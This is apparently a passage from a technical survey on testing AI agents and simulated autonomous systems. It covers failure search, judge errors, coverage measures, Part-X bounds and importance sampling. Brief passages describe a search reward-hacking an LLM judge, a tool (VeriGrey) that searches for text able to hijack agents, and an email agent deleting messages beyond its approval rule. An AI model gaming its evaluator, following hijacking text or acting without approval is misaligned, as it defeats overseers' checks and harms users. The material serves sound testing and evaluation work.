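For an agent, a new test needs more than a new message. It needs files or databases that work, a task that the agent can complete, and a program that checks the result. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeAgent*, automate all of this, starting from benchmark tasks that an agent has already failed:

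1. A language model builds a variation of the task, with its own environment, instruction, checking program and reference solution.
2. The program runs the reference solution, which must pass, and a run in which nobody does anything, which must fail. Another model session then reads the test and looks for flaws.
3. The agent attempts the task. If it fails, a language model explains the error, for example that the agent computed a total but stopped before saving the report.
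4. The program builds *sibling tasks* that contain the same suspected trigger in a different setting. If the original task was to analyze a spreadsheet and save the result, a sibling might ask for a database query and a file in another format.
5. The same agent attempts the siblings, and a judge decides whether the same error occurs again.

ProbeAgent collected 1,244 failures from 22 agents, which combined 15 models with seven harnesses. It then grouped failures with the same cause and wrote a description for each group. In a sample of 30 failures, two people accepted 90% of the assigned descriptions and rejected 83% of similar but wrong ones. However, 361 of the 565 groups contain only one failure.

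Failure counts can't be used to rank the agents, because each search took a different course. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 143 recorded failures in one harness and 37 in another, but the tests differed. To compare agents, Huang and colleagues reran several of them on five fixed environments, with 18 runs each. Failure rates ranged from 22% for Kimi K3 to 94% for GPT-5.4-nano. Even these rates apply only to those five environments, which the researchers had picked for separating the agents well.

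### Failures that were only bad luck

A language-model agent can fail a scenario once and pass it the next four times. A search for the worst results will therefore also collect scenarios that the agent failed only by chance.

Suppose a tester has 1,000 scenarios, the agent fails each of them 10% of the time, and the tester runs each one five times. The chance that one scenario fails at least three times is

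10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086

so about nine of the 1,000 will do so. They look like scenarios with a failure rate of 60% or more, although they are no worse than the other 991.

Now suppose that ten of the 1,000 scenarios have a true failure rate of 60%. About seven of those will fail at least three of their five runs, but so will eight or nine of the ordinary scenarios, so more than half of the scenarios the tester flags as the worst will be false leads.

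The tester can fix this by giving each promising scenario 20 fresh runs. An ordinary scenario will fail about twice and a truly bad one about 12 times. If the tester keeps only scenarios with at least seven failures, an ordinary one has a 0.2% chance of being kept and a bad one a 99% chance. This takes about 300 runs for 15 scenarios, compared with 5,000 for the original search.

The tester should leave the first five runs out of the new estimate, because they chose the scenario for its failures in those runs and including them would bias the estimate upward. If a scenario fails three of its first five runs and two of the next 20, counting all 25 gives a failure rate of 20%, twice the 10% rate in the later runs.

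Evolutionary searches make this problem worse by using scenarios that failed often by chance as parents for new ones. In a quality-diversity archive, a scenario with a true failure rate of 10% that happened to fail in three of five runs can keep out one with a true rate of 40% that failed in only two. Rerunning the stored scenarios periodically keeps these mistakes from lasting.

STELLAR runs each request once, so any single failure it reports may be due to chance. But chance alone can't explain why it finds more failures than random sampling. Each new request derived from a failed one gets its own run, so if the features made no difference, these requests would fail as often as random ones. The comparison between methods is therefore more reliable than any individual failure STELLAR reports.

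One type of failure in BMW's navigation assistant was calls that failed for technical reasons, and 91% of these occurred in STELLAR's runs. Some requests may trigger the error, or an outage may have coincided with the runs. Repeating the failed requests on another day would help show which explanation is right.

ProbeAgent's sibling tasks go a step further than reruns, because they test the explanation as well as the failure. The program proposed 239 explanations and tested 119 of them on siblings:

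| Result on sibling tasks | Explanations |
| --- | --- |
| The error recurred in at least two-thirds of the siblings | 20 |
| It recurred in some, but fewer than two-thirds | 26 |
| It recurred in none | 48 |
| The program had tested fewer than three siblings | 25 |

Among the 94 explanations with at least three sibling tasks, about half never recurred. Some of those were probably wrong or applied only to the original task. Others may describe errors that are real but rare. If an agent makes a mistake in 5% of runs, there is a 63% chance that the mistake won't appear in nine new runs on three sibling tasks.

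### Searches that exploit the judge

Repeating a test doesn't remove errors that a judge makes consistently. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies. If a tester collects 100 harmless replies to the same request and reports a failure as soon as the judge flags one, the chance of a false report is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. With 500 replies, it is over 99%.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found this effect in published ways of getting models to produce harmful text. The study tested four judges against 6,642 human labels. On average, the judges did only slightly better than a coin flip, and their mistakes inflated the reported success of many attacks, especially those that sample many replies and keep the worst one.

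People had labeled only replies that another automatic judge had already flagged, so the result doesn't apply to all replies. But a search returns flagged replies, and a judge that does well on ordinary conversations may do badly on them.

The researchers suggest requiring several flagged replies before counting a failure. In the example with 100 replies, requiring three flags instead of one lowers the chance of a false report from 63% to 8%. They also suggest multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that people confirm. If a search reports success on 80% of requests and people confirm half of the flags, the corrected rate is 40%.

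With either remedy, the tester still can't tell which of the remaining finds are real, and requiring several flags works only if the judge's errors are random. A search that uses the judge's score as feedback can favor inputs that the judge scores incorrectly. For example, a rubric for detecting when the target abandons a correct answer might check whether the target writes "I made a mistake". An investigator could learn to ask for a short story in which a character says those words. It would receive the full reward every time, and every rerun would appear to confirm the failure.

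*Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* warns of such reward hacking when a language model verifies the results. One defense is to use a judge that was not part of the search to confirm the failures. STELLAR's safety tests do this only partly. They use a graded score during the search and a separate pass/fail verdict afterwards, but GPT-4o-mini gives both. If it misjudges a certain kind of reply during the search, it may do so again in the verdict.

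A state check removes the need for a judge to read the reply. In the car-control tests, the program compares the final state of the simulated car with the state the user asked for, and also looks for changes nobody requested. One assistant said it had set the temperature, closed the windows and turned off the headlights, but the headlights had not changed, which a judge could not have known from the reply alone.

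State checks can also have loopholes. In ProbeAgent's 1,451 attempts to build a test, the reviewing model found 565 in which the agent could have passed by taking a shortcut instead of doing the intended work. Running the reference solution doesn't expose these shortcuts, because that solution does the work properly. In 323 attempts, the checking program didn't test the requested result, and in 255 it enforced a rule that wasn't in the instructions. The reviewing model rejected 638 candidates that had passed the automatic runs.

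A search can also favor invalid test requests. Two experts reviewed 50 of STELLAR's navigation requests and judged 93.5% valid on average. If the other 6.5% always led to a recorded failure and valid requests did so 10% of the time, invalid requests would make up 41% of recorded failures, even before the search started generating new requests from them.

One request in the car-control study told the assistant to "drop the temperature 25 degrees", and the assistant asked whether it should set the cabin to 25°C. The study lists this question as unnecessary. But lowering the temperature by 25 degrees would be absurd, so the assistant was arguably right to ask, and the error may be in the request, which a language model wrote.

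### Automated search and expert testers

None of these studies compared expert testers with an automated search on the same system, given the same amount of time. The nearest comparison is an interview in which Sorokin and colleagues showed nine types of failure in BMW's navigation assistant to an expert with seven years of experience testing such systems. The expert already knew six of them from earlier tests and had seen a seventh in a different form. The other two were new: the assistant misread a place name when the request contained altered words, and it showed users technical text meant for developers.

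This suggests that automated tests can add to what a company's own testers find. The interview didn't cover failures that the testers knew about and the search had missed. Sorokin and colleagues' figures give little support for their conclusion that STELLAR is especially good at finding uncommon failures. STELLAR found 83% and 60% of the failures of the two new types, and between 48% and 91% of those of the familiar types.

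EMBER's advantage over benchmark tests does not show that it outperforms human testers. People helped write those tests before the newer models existed, and the tests could not change in response to a model's answers. A person talking with the model could have adapted, as the investigator did. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* predicts that further progress will "narrow the gap between automated and human-driven red-teaming", where red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave.

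People also decide what most of these searches can find. BMW's experts helped choose STELLAR's style features and define what counts as a failure. To search for failures like the one Summer Yue reported, someone would first have to add inbox size to the features. A program could then try hundreds of sizes and instructions far faster than a person.

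## Measuring coverage and deciding when to stop

A program that tries hundreds of inbox sizes and instructions may still find no failure. How much a tester can conclude from that depends on how likely the search was to find a failure if one existed, which nobody knows for a new system. For example, random sampling never found an input that violates AT1, the competition's 20-second speed limit for a car, although such inputs exist. A tool with an 80% chance of finding a failure in each trial would find none in two trials 4% of the time, and a tool with a 50% chance would find none 25% of the time.

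A tester can get a rough idea of what the search is able to find by planting a failure. In the email agent's harness, they could add an approval check that stops working above 3,000 messages and see whether the search finds it. If the search misses it, finding nothing in the real agent means little. If the search finds it, the tester knows only that the search can find failures of roughly that kind.

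Coverage measures how much of a defined space the tests have exercised, whether or not any test failed. Testers apply it to several different spaces:

| Space | Full coverage means | A failure that could remain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters | Tests in every part of the range, or with every pair of values | One that needs three particular values |
| Behaviors | Every tool, or every pair of consecutive tool calls, occurs in some run | The right tool with a wrong argument |
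| Requirements | Every requirement has a run that could have broken it | Harm that no requirement mentions |
| Network internals | Every neuron is active in some test | One that depends on a combination of neurons |

### Spreading tests evenly

Random tests form clusters and leave gaps. *Low-discrepancy sampling* spreads them more evenly. If every parameter runs from 0 to 1, the discrepancy of m tests is

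D = the largest value of | (number of tests in B) / m − volume of B |, over all boxes B

Suppose a box takes up 10% of the space but contains only 60 of 1,000 tests, or 6%. The discrepancy is then at least 0.04.

The *Halton sequence* is one way to keep it low. To get the i-th value of a parameter, the tester writes i in a prime base, reverses the digits and puts them after the point. In base 2, the number 4 is 100, which becomes 0.001, or 1/8. Each parameter uses a different prime. For the van scenario, with base 2 for the car's speed (30–50 km/h) and base 3 for its distance when the pedestrian appears (5–60 m), the first tests are:

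| Test | Base 2 | Base 3 | Speed | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 40 km/h | 23.3 m |
| 2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 35 km/h | 41.7 m |
| 3 | 3/4 | 1/9 | 45 km/h | 11.1 m |
| 4 | 1/8 | 4/9 | 32.5 km/h | 29.4 m |

The tester can stop after any number of tests and still have a fairly even spread. Dreossi and colleagues also use a *lattice*, whose i-th point out of m is

(i/m, {i·α₁}, {i·α₂}, …)

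where the α's are irrational numbers and the braces mean "keep only the part after the decimal point". Here the tester has to choose m in advance. Their lattice of 1,000 road pictures exposed Inception-v3's isolated error.

Spacing tests evenly helps less as the number of parameters grows. With three parameters, 1,000 tests are enough for a grid with ten values per parameter, but with ten parameters they are enough for only about two values each.

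### Covering pairs of values

When parameters take a few separate values, testers can count combinations. Suppose tests of an email agent vary ten factors, such as inbox size, type of instruction and the sender's tone, with four values each. Testing every combination would take 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 runs.

*Pairwise testing* requires only that every pair of values from two different factors occur together in some test. Ten factors with four values each form 45 pairs of factors, and each pair of factors has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, for a total of 720 pairs of values. One test covers 45 of them, so the suite needs at least 720 / 45 = 16 tests.

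Sixteen tests are not enough. They would cover every pair of values only if no pair occurred twice. Each value would then appear in exactly four tests, so any test would share its inbox size with three others, its instruction with another three, and so on. With ten factors, that would require 30 other tests, but there are only 15.

Pairwise suites save the most when each run takes a lot of time or money. If runs take little of either, random testing comes close to the same coverage, since 100 random tests leave on average only about one of the 720 pairs uncovered.

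Pairwise testing can miss a failure that occurs only when three factors take particular values together. For example, an agent might delete messages only if the inbox is large, the user gives the approval rule once at the start, and the task takes many steps. With four values per factor, any three factors have 64 combinations, so a suite of 24 tests misses at least 40 of them. Covering all triples takes at least 64 tests, and inboxes larger than the four chosen sizes would still be untested.

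### Covering what an agent does

Many different messages can lead an agent to make the same tool call, so covering its inputs doesn't guarantee variety in its actions. *AgentAssay* (2026) proposes measuring an agent's coverage of tools, paths, states, boundary values and models. The simplest measure, tool coverage, is the share of available tools that the agent used in at least one test. If the tests trigger three of an agent's ten tools, tool coverage is 0.30. A tool called once with a trivial input counts as much as one called a hundred times with varied inputs.

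Tracking the order of tool calls gives more detail than tracking only which tools an agent used. An agent that searches and then deletes uses the same tools as one that deletes and then searches, but only the first has checked what it is deleting. *Evaluating LLMs on Sequential API Call Through Automated Test Generation* (2025) counts pairs of adjacent calls. Its test generator, StateGen, favors pairs that earlier tests have not covered, and it reached higher coverage faster than random generation. Tests that a language model wrote from the documentation alone covered far fewer pairs than randomly generated tests, so asking a model for tests does not guarantee variety.

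*VeriGrey* (2026) records whole sequences of tool calls, including arguments such as file paths, while it searches for text that can hijack an agent. It uses these records to choose which texts to mutate and how often. Covering every sequence is infeasible because ten tools allow 100 ordered pairs but 100,000 sequences of five calls, even before counting arguments.

Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, measure coverage against a list of what each agent in a group may and may not do. In their customer-service example, one agent receives requests and passes them to a second that answers questions or a third that changes seats. The list has 13 items: three agents to reach, two permitted uses of a tool, four forbidden uses, and four handovers between agents. Coverage is the share of items for which at least one test produced the required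 evidence.

The question-answering agent is forbidden to change seats, but if it never does so during testing, perhaps no test asked it to. Kahani and Bagherzadeh therefore don't count the absence of a forbidden call as coverage, and they have a language model write requests that tempt the agent to make one. The same problem arises with requirements on physical systems. AT6a limits a car's speed only if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute, so a suite in which the engine always exceeds 3,000 has not tested the speed limit.

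The evaluation covered ten groups of agents, with up to five attempts per item. In the paper's detailed results, the tests exercised 45 of 65 permitted tool uses and 31 of 41 handovers, though the abstract gives slightly different totals. The tests also provoked 23 of 248 forbidden calls. The other 225 restrictions may hold, or the requests may have been too weak to break them.

The count of 23 may also be too low. In the customer-service example, during a test designed to tempt the seat-changing agent to look up an answer, the agent that receives requests made that forbidden lookup instead. The program recorded this as off-target and did not count it, and the summary lists no violations for the four restrictions.

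Coverage also doesn't show that the agent did its job properly. When the researchers made a tool return garbled data, the agent sometimes turned it into a plausible answer. The test still passed, because it checked only that the agent called the tool, didn't crash, gave a reply and didn't reveal the raw error.

Testers can measure coverage of the harness code too. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) examined decisions in harness code that depend on a language model and asked whether existing tests exercised both outcomes:

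| What the decision concerns | Both outcomes tested |
| --- | --- |
| Policy checks, such as whether to allow an action | 50.0% |
| Handling of tool actions | 38.2% |
| The agent's accumulated context | 21.7% |
| Text the model generated | 17.7% |

An agent decides whether to compact a long conversation based on the context it has accumulated. If Summer Yue's explanation of her agent's deletions is right, her test inbox exercised only one outcome of that decision, the one where the agent doesn't compact.

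Existing safety benchmarks also have gaps. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) derived safety rules from benchmarks and measured what share of newly generated unsafe cases the rules failed to cover. For an email agent using GPT-4o-mini, the rules missed 56.4% of the cases from the study's own generator but only 31.8% of those from a simpler one. The measured gap therefore depends on the generator used.

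These figures show what tests exercised or left out, but not whether a suite with higher coverage finds more failures. To find out, researchers would have to compare suites of equal size, since a larger suite will usually both cover more and find more failures.

### Neuron coverage

Researchers have made similar checks for neural networks, with discouraging results. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) introduced *neuron coverage*, which counts a neuron as covered if its output exceeds a threshold in at least one test. The idea came from ordinary software testing, where a line of code that no test runs may contain an undetected bug.

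Li, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, found no strong correlation between structural coverage and the number of misclassified inputs in sets of natural test inputs. Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, generated tests to raise neuron coverage and found that these tests exposed fewer defects and looked less natural.

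The analogy between neuron coverage and code coverage is weak partly because a neuron has no separate function that a test can check. Its effect depends on many other neurons, and tests can activate every neuron individually without producing the combination that causes an error. Neuron coverage is now mainly of historical interest as a guide to finding failures.

### Part-X: dividing the space and measuring the part that fails

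Coverage gives the share of a space that tests have exercised, but a tester would rather know what share of it fails. Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021), in *Part-X*, present an algorithm that estimates this share:

1. It runs tests across the whole input space and fits a Gaussian process, the surrogate model that Bayesian optimization also uses.
2. It calculates the lowest and highest plausible robustness in the region. If even the lowest is above zero, it labels the region as satisfying the requirement. If even the highest is below zero, it labels the region as violating it.
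3. If neither applies, it cuts the region in two along a randomly chosen parameter and repeats the process in each half with a separate model.
4. It keeps testing labeled regions, especially where the model gives failure a higher probability, and withdraws a label if new results contradict it.
5. It stops when it has used up its tests, or when every remaining region has a label or is too small to cut.
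6. It adds up the volume where the models predict negative robustness and divides by the volume of the whole space.

Separate models help when robustness jumps, for instance at a gear change, because a jump in one region doesn't distort predictions elsewhere.

Pedrielli and colleagues tested Part-X on a simulated F-16 with software designed to keep it from hitting the ground. The search varied three starting angles and was run 50 times, with up to 5,000 simulations per run. The table shows 95% bounds on the share of the search space that leads to failure.

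| Starting altitude | Runs that found a crash | Bounds on failing share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2,300 ft | 50 of 50 | 0.0671% to 0.0702% |
| 2,338 ft | 35 of 50 | 0 to 0.0012% |
| 2,338.4 ft | 4 of 50 | 0 to 0.0009% |
| 2,338.5 ft | 0 of 50 | 0 to 0.0009% |

At 2,300 feet, random sampling gave 0.0679%, so Part-X's estimate was accurate. Pedrielli and colleagues call an interval inconclusive if it contains zero. But at 2,338.4 feet, four runs had found a crash, which proves that the aircraft can fail. The interval doesn't take those crashes into account and is almost the same as the one at 2,338.5 feet, where no run found a crash.

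### A bound of zero with counterexamples

The falsification competition also publishes Part-X bounds. For CCx, which requires each of five cars to stay more than 7.5 units behind the next, Khandait and colleagues list both the lower and upper bounds as zero. Yet Part-X found counterexamples in nine of ten trials in the free format and in all ten in the fixed format. Ernst (2022) had already published the same figures in *ARCH-COMP 2022*. Neither report analyzes them in depth.

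The bounds can't mean that no failing input exists. Rounding is also an unlikely explanation, because the same table has bounds as small as 0.0027%. The failures can't be isolated points with no volume either, because random sampling also found failures, and it would almost never hit such points.

Random sampling can be used to check the bounds. For AT51, for example, it took an average of 20.5 simulations to find a failure, which suggests that about 4.9% of inputs fail. The table compares such estimates with Part-X's bounds in the fixed format. The estimate for CCx also counts the simulations in unsuccessful trials.

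| Requirement | Part-X trials with a counterexample | Part-X bounds on failing share | Estimate from random sampling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AT51 | 10 of 10 | 22.2% to 58.6% | 4.9% |
| AT52 | 10 of 10 | 0 to 0 | 1.3% |
| CC5 | 10 of 10 | 20.9% to 59.0% | 2.7% |
| CCx | 10 of 10 | 0 to 0 | 0.07% |
| CC4 | 0 of 10 | 0 to 0 | No failure in 15,000 simulations |

With only ten trials per requirement, the random estimates could be wrong by a factor of about two, or somewhat more for CCx. An error that size is far too small to explain the differences. The bounds are too low for AT52 and CCx and too high for AT51 and CC5. Other tools found counterexamples for CC4, so its bounds of zero to zero don't mean that the system is safe.

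The likely explanation is how Part-X calculates its bounds. Ernst defines the failing share as the part of the space where the *surrogate models* predict a violation. A Gaussian process passes through every measured value, so it predicts a violation at the counterexample itself. But if it predicts success at the points right around the counterexample, the violation adds almost nothing to that share.

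In the F-16 study, the bounds also came from the spread of results over repeated runs. If the competition's bounds do too, an interval of zero to zero means that all ten runs estimated a share of zero. The interval then measures how closely the runs agree, so it can be narrow even when the estimates are wrong.

Having more parameters makes such errors more likely. The F-16 search had three, while a fixed-format input for the five cars has 40. Halving each of those 40 parameters' ranges once would create 2⁴⁰ regions, or about a trillion, and Part-X had at most 2,000 simulations per trial. Almost all of its results about the space are therefore extrapolation.

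Pedrielli and colleagues prove limits on how much volume Part-X mislabels, but the proofs assume that robustness is smooth within regions and that the models fit well. The scores for AT51 and AT52 take only a few fixed values, which makes a good fit harder. A tester can check the result by drawing fresh random inputs. For AT52, 300 inputs would have included about four failures, enough to refute a bound of zero. The same check on CCx would take several thousand.

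The fraction of the input space that causes failures, even when measured accurately, equals the probability of failure only if all inputs are equally likely. If drivers rarely press the throttle fully, a failure at full throttle may take up 1% of the input space but occur far less than 1% of the time in use.

### Estimating what the search has not found

A search that has found failures leaves a different question, which is how many kinds it has missed. Counting failures doesn't help, because a hundred may share one cause. ProbeLLM, which asks language models follow-up questions about earlier errors, therefore aims for both variety and repeated evidence. Huang and colleagues suggest scoring a set of failures as

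U = min(n₁, m) + min(n₂, m) + …

where n₁, n₂ and so on are the numbers of failures of each type, and m is the most that count for one type. With m = 3, ten failures of a single type score 3, and ten spread evenly over five types score 10.

This score covers only the types already found. The *Good-Turing estimate*, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, concerns the rest. Suppose 1,000 random tests produce 60 failures of 20 types:

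| How often a type occurred | Types | Failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Once | 12 | 12 |
| Twice | 4 | 8 |
| More often | 4 | 40 |

The chance that the next random test shows a new type is about

(types seen once) / (number of tests) = 12 / 1,000 = 1.2%

A test picked at random from the 1,000 shows a failure type absent from the other 999 only if it is one of the 12 whose type occurred once. The chance of that is 12 in 1,000. The next test will be compared with 1,000 earlier tests instead of 999, so its chance of showing a new failure type is about the same.

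With so few types, the estimate is rough, and a 95% interval runs from about 0.3% to 2.1%. The estimate also doesn't show how many types are missing, because the 1.2% could be spread over dozens or thousands. A related formula by Anne Chao gives an approximate minimum of 12² / (2 × 4) = 18 missing types, where 12 is the number of types seen once and 4 is the number seen twice. Both estimates depend on how the tester defines a type. Treating every wrong file name as a separate type would raise the number of types seen once, even though the agent hasn't changed.

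Above all, the tests must be independent draws from the same distribution. A search breaks this assumption because it uses earlier results to choose each test. Suppose a program follows every new failure with five small variations that fail in the same way. Each type then occurs six times. Because no type occurs exactly once, the formula gives a 0% chance of finding a new type, however many remain. A search that avoids failures similar to those in its archive leaves many types with a single example, which raises the estimate.

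The formula could be misleading for ProbeAgent's failures, because they came from 22 agents and the program chose many tests because of earlier failures. Of the 1,244 failures, 361 were the only ones in their group, so the formula would give a 29% chance that the next failure is of a new type. That figure can't be used to predict failures in ordinary use or even in the next search.

A tester can run a search and then draw a separate set of random tests. If the search found 20 types of failure and 500 random tests reveal six types, including one the search missed, the search's list is incomplete. The tester can apply the Good-Turing formula to the 500 random tests alone.

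### When to stop

The reason for stopping determines what a tester can claim afterwards:

| Stop when | Claim it supports |
| --- | --- |
| A budget set in advance runs out | These tests found these failures |
| The suite has covered every chosen pair, tool or restriction | The tests exercised each of them at least once |
| A set number of tests in a row shows no new failure type | This search has become unproductive |
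| A set number of fresh random tests is complete | The failure probability is probably below a certain bound |

The third rule is a good reason to change methods. If 500 variations of user messages reveal no new types of failure, it may be better to vary inbox sizes or tool errors in the next 500 tests. But the rule is a poor reason to release a system, because a search also stops finding new types when it is stuck in one part of the input space.

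Only the last rule supports a claim about how often the system fails. For example, if 3,000 independent runs from the operational distribution show no failure, the failure probability is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. Tests from an earlier search don't count toward the 3,000.

The search can still make the final tests more efficient. In *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) begin with starting conditions that are safe under a simplified model. In one example, the car in the simplified model can brake at 8 m/s², but the car under test can brake at only 3 m/s². They search adaptively for the region where failures concentrate. They then draw new, independent samples from a known distribution that favors this region, correct for the oversampling, and calculate the bound from these samples alone. If the search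 has picked the wrong region, the bound is looser but still valid.

Testers also need to decide in advance how often they will look at the results. Pedrielli, Khandait and colleagues (2023), in the journal version of *Part-X*, suggest adding tests until the estimate is as certain as desired. But a tester who stops at the first favorable result is more likely to accept a system that fails too often. Suppose each batch of tests has a 5% chance of making such a system look acceptable. A tester who runs up to five separate batches and stops at the first good one has a 23% chance of accepting the system. Allowing each batch only a 1% chance of error keeps the total chance below 5%.

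For the email agent, a tester could cover all pairs of settings, search until 500 tests in a row show no new failure type, fix the failures found, and then run 3,000 new random scenarios. If one of those fails and the tester fixes the agent again, the 3,000 runs no longer count toward the bound, because they tested a different system. The tester needs a new set of random scenarios, and can add the failed one to the tests that every later version must pass.

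## Estimating how often a simulated system fails

The share of runs that fail during a search depends on the search as well as on the system, so it is not a failure rate. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck in a simulator. A car cuts in ahead of the truck while noise distorts the truck's measurement of the car's position. They chose the noise in three ways:

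| Choice of noise | Runs | Runs that ended in a collision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random draws from an assumed noise model | 2,000 | 0% |
| A diffusion model trained on the most dangerous runs | 300 | 3.1% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% |

The truck and the situation are the same in all three rows. Adaptive stress testing learns to cause collisions, so its share rises with training even if the truck rarely fails in use. In preliminary trials, raising the search's learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.001 cut the share from 96% to 3%, with the truck's software unchanged. *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2023), from NASA, trained a similar search on ACAS sXu, a collision avoidance system for small drones. The search caused a failure in 97% of runs, which shows how well it had learned to cause failures.

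Only the 2,000 random runs contained noise in the proportions that the noise model specifies, so only they can directly support a claim about how often the system fails.

### Counting failures in random runs

*Plain Monte Carlo* estimation draws N scenarios from the operational distribution p(x), the probabilities with which scenarios occur in use, and divides the number of failures by N. If the true failure probability is P, the typical relative error ε and the number of runs needed are

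ε = √((1 − P) / (N · P)), so N = (1 − P) / (P · ε²)

as Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, explain. For a probability of 1 in 100,000 and an error of 10%, N is about ten million. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the same result as a rule of thumb: a probability of 10⁻ʳ takes 10ʳ⁺² runs. Ten million runs would produce about 100 failures, and a count of 100 typically varies by √100 = 10. If each run took a minute, one machine would need 19 years.

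Testers need far fewer runs to show that a probability is below some limit. If a system fails with probability P, the chance that N independent runs all pass is (1 − P)ᴺ. Setting this to 5% and solving for P gives the 95% upper bound:

P = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

| Runs without a failure | Failure probability is below, with 95% confidence |
| --- | --- |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 |

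If one of the 3,000 runs fails, the bound rises to about 0.16%. In general, the bound after k failures is the highest P at which k or fewer failures have at least a 5% chance.

For the truck, 2,000 runs without a collision give an upper bound of 0.15%, so the collision rate could still be as high as one in about 670 such cut-ins. This bound applies only to this situation and this noise model.

### Importance sampling

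A tester can make failures more frequent in the tests and then correct for having done so. *Importance sampling* draws scenarios from a different distribution q(x), the proposal distribution. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves the failure probability unchanged:

P(fail) = Σ p(x) · 1[x fails] = Σ q(x) · (p(x) / q(x)) · 1[x fails]

The right-hand side is an average over scenarios drawn from q, in which each failure counts as w(x) = p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. With N scenarios x₁ to x_N from q, the estimate is therefore

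(1/N) · (w(x₁) · 1[x₁ fails] + … + w(x_N) · 1[x_N fails])

On average, this equals the true probability, provided that q can produce every failing scenario that p can.

Suppose it rains in 0.1% of drives, a car fails in 10% of rainy drives, and it never fails in dry weather. Its true failure probability is 0.001 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. The tester makes it rain in half of 1,000 simulated drives:

| Weather | Share in use | Share in the tests | Weight | Test runs | Expected failures |
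| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rain | 0.1% | 50% | 0.1 / 50 = 0.002 | 500 | 50 |
| Dry | 99.9% | 50% | 99.9 / 50 = 1.998 | 500 | 0 |

Although 5% of the tests fail, the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.0001, which is correct. The estimate's typical error is about 14%. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 526,000 runs to match that accuracy.

Now suppose that 0.5% of drives are foggy and the car fails in 20% of those. The tester forgot about fog, so every dry test run has clear air. The tests still produce about 50 failures, all in rain, and the estimate is still 1 in 10,000 with an apparent error of 14%. The true probability is 0.0001 + 0.005 × 0.2 = 0.0011, or 11 times as high. More runs from this proposal would reduce the apparent error without correcting the estimate.

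One precaution is a *defensive mixture*, which draws a share α of the scenarios from the distribution that favors suspected failures and the rest from p itself. Dietrich and colleagues show that no weight can then exceed 1/(1 − α). With α = 0.5, half of the tests have natural weather, so fog can occur and the estimate is unbiased. But 1,000 runs would contain only 0.5 fog failures on average, with a 61% chance of none. If one occurs, its weight of 2 raises the estimate from 1 in 10,000 to 21 in 10,000.

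### Checking an estimate

A standard diagnostic for such problems is the *effective sample size*, calculated here over the failing runs:

(w₁ + w₂ + …)² / (w₁² + w₂² + …)

For 50 rain failures with equal weights, the effective sample size is 50. Adding one fog failure with a weight of 2 lowers it to 1.1, so the tester can see that the estimate depends almost entirely on one run. But if the tests contain no fog failure, it stays at 50 and the tester gets no warning.

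Dietrich and colleagues derive an upper bound that remains valid in this case. With N runs, a highest possible weight W and an accepted error chance β, it is

estimate + √(2V · ln(2/β) / N) + 7W · ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1))

where V is the sample variance of the weighted results, counting passes as zero. For the defensive mixture with 1,000 runs, β = 5% and no fog failure, the bound is about 1.7%. That is safely above the true 0.11% but too loose to be useful, since 1,000 clean runs of plain Monte Carlo would give a bound of 0.3%. The last term falls in proportion to the number of runs, so with a million runs it would be only 0.0017%.

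New random runs can show that an estimate is wrong, as they can with Part-X's bounds. If the true failure probability is 0.11%, 3,000 runs have a 96% chance of including at least one failure, most likely in fog.

Long simulations cause a different problem. If the tester changes the probabilities at every time step, the weight of a run is the product of the ratios at all its steps. Suppose each ratio is 0.9 or 1.1 with equal chance under q. The average weight is exactly 1, but the average squared weight is 1.01 to the power of the number of steps. After 100 steps, the average squared weight is about 2.7, so 1,000 runs give an estimate about as precise as 370 equally weighted runs would. After 1,000 steps, it is about 21,000, so 21,000 runs give an estimate about as precise as a single run would if all runs were equally weighted.

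### Methods for finding the failures that matter

The best possible proposal would contain only failures, in the proportions in which they occur in use:

q*(x) = p(x) · 1[x fails] / P(fail)

Every weight would then equal P(fail), so a single run would give the exact answer. But the formula for this distribution contains P(fail), which the tester is trying to find, so practical methods approximate the distribution or move toward it in stages.

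| Method | What guides it | With several failure modes | With many dimensions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy method | The lowest-scoring scenarios so far | A simple distribution can't fit them all | Weights become unstable |
| Multilevel splitting | Increasingly strict limits on the score | All samples may descend from one mode | Random changes explore slowly |
| Neural bridge sampling | The score and its gradient | Samples may not reach every mode | Gradients help, but successive distributions must overlap |
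| Bayesian safety validation | A surrogate's predictions | The surrogate may miss a small mode | The surrogate needs many more runs |
| Sampling the distribution of failures | Gradients, or a model trained on dangerous runs | Samples may come from only some modes | Gradients or learned models help, at extra cost |

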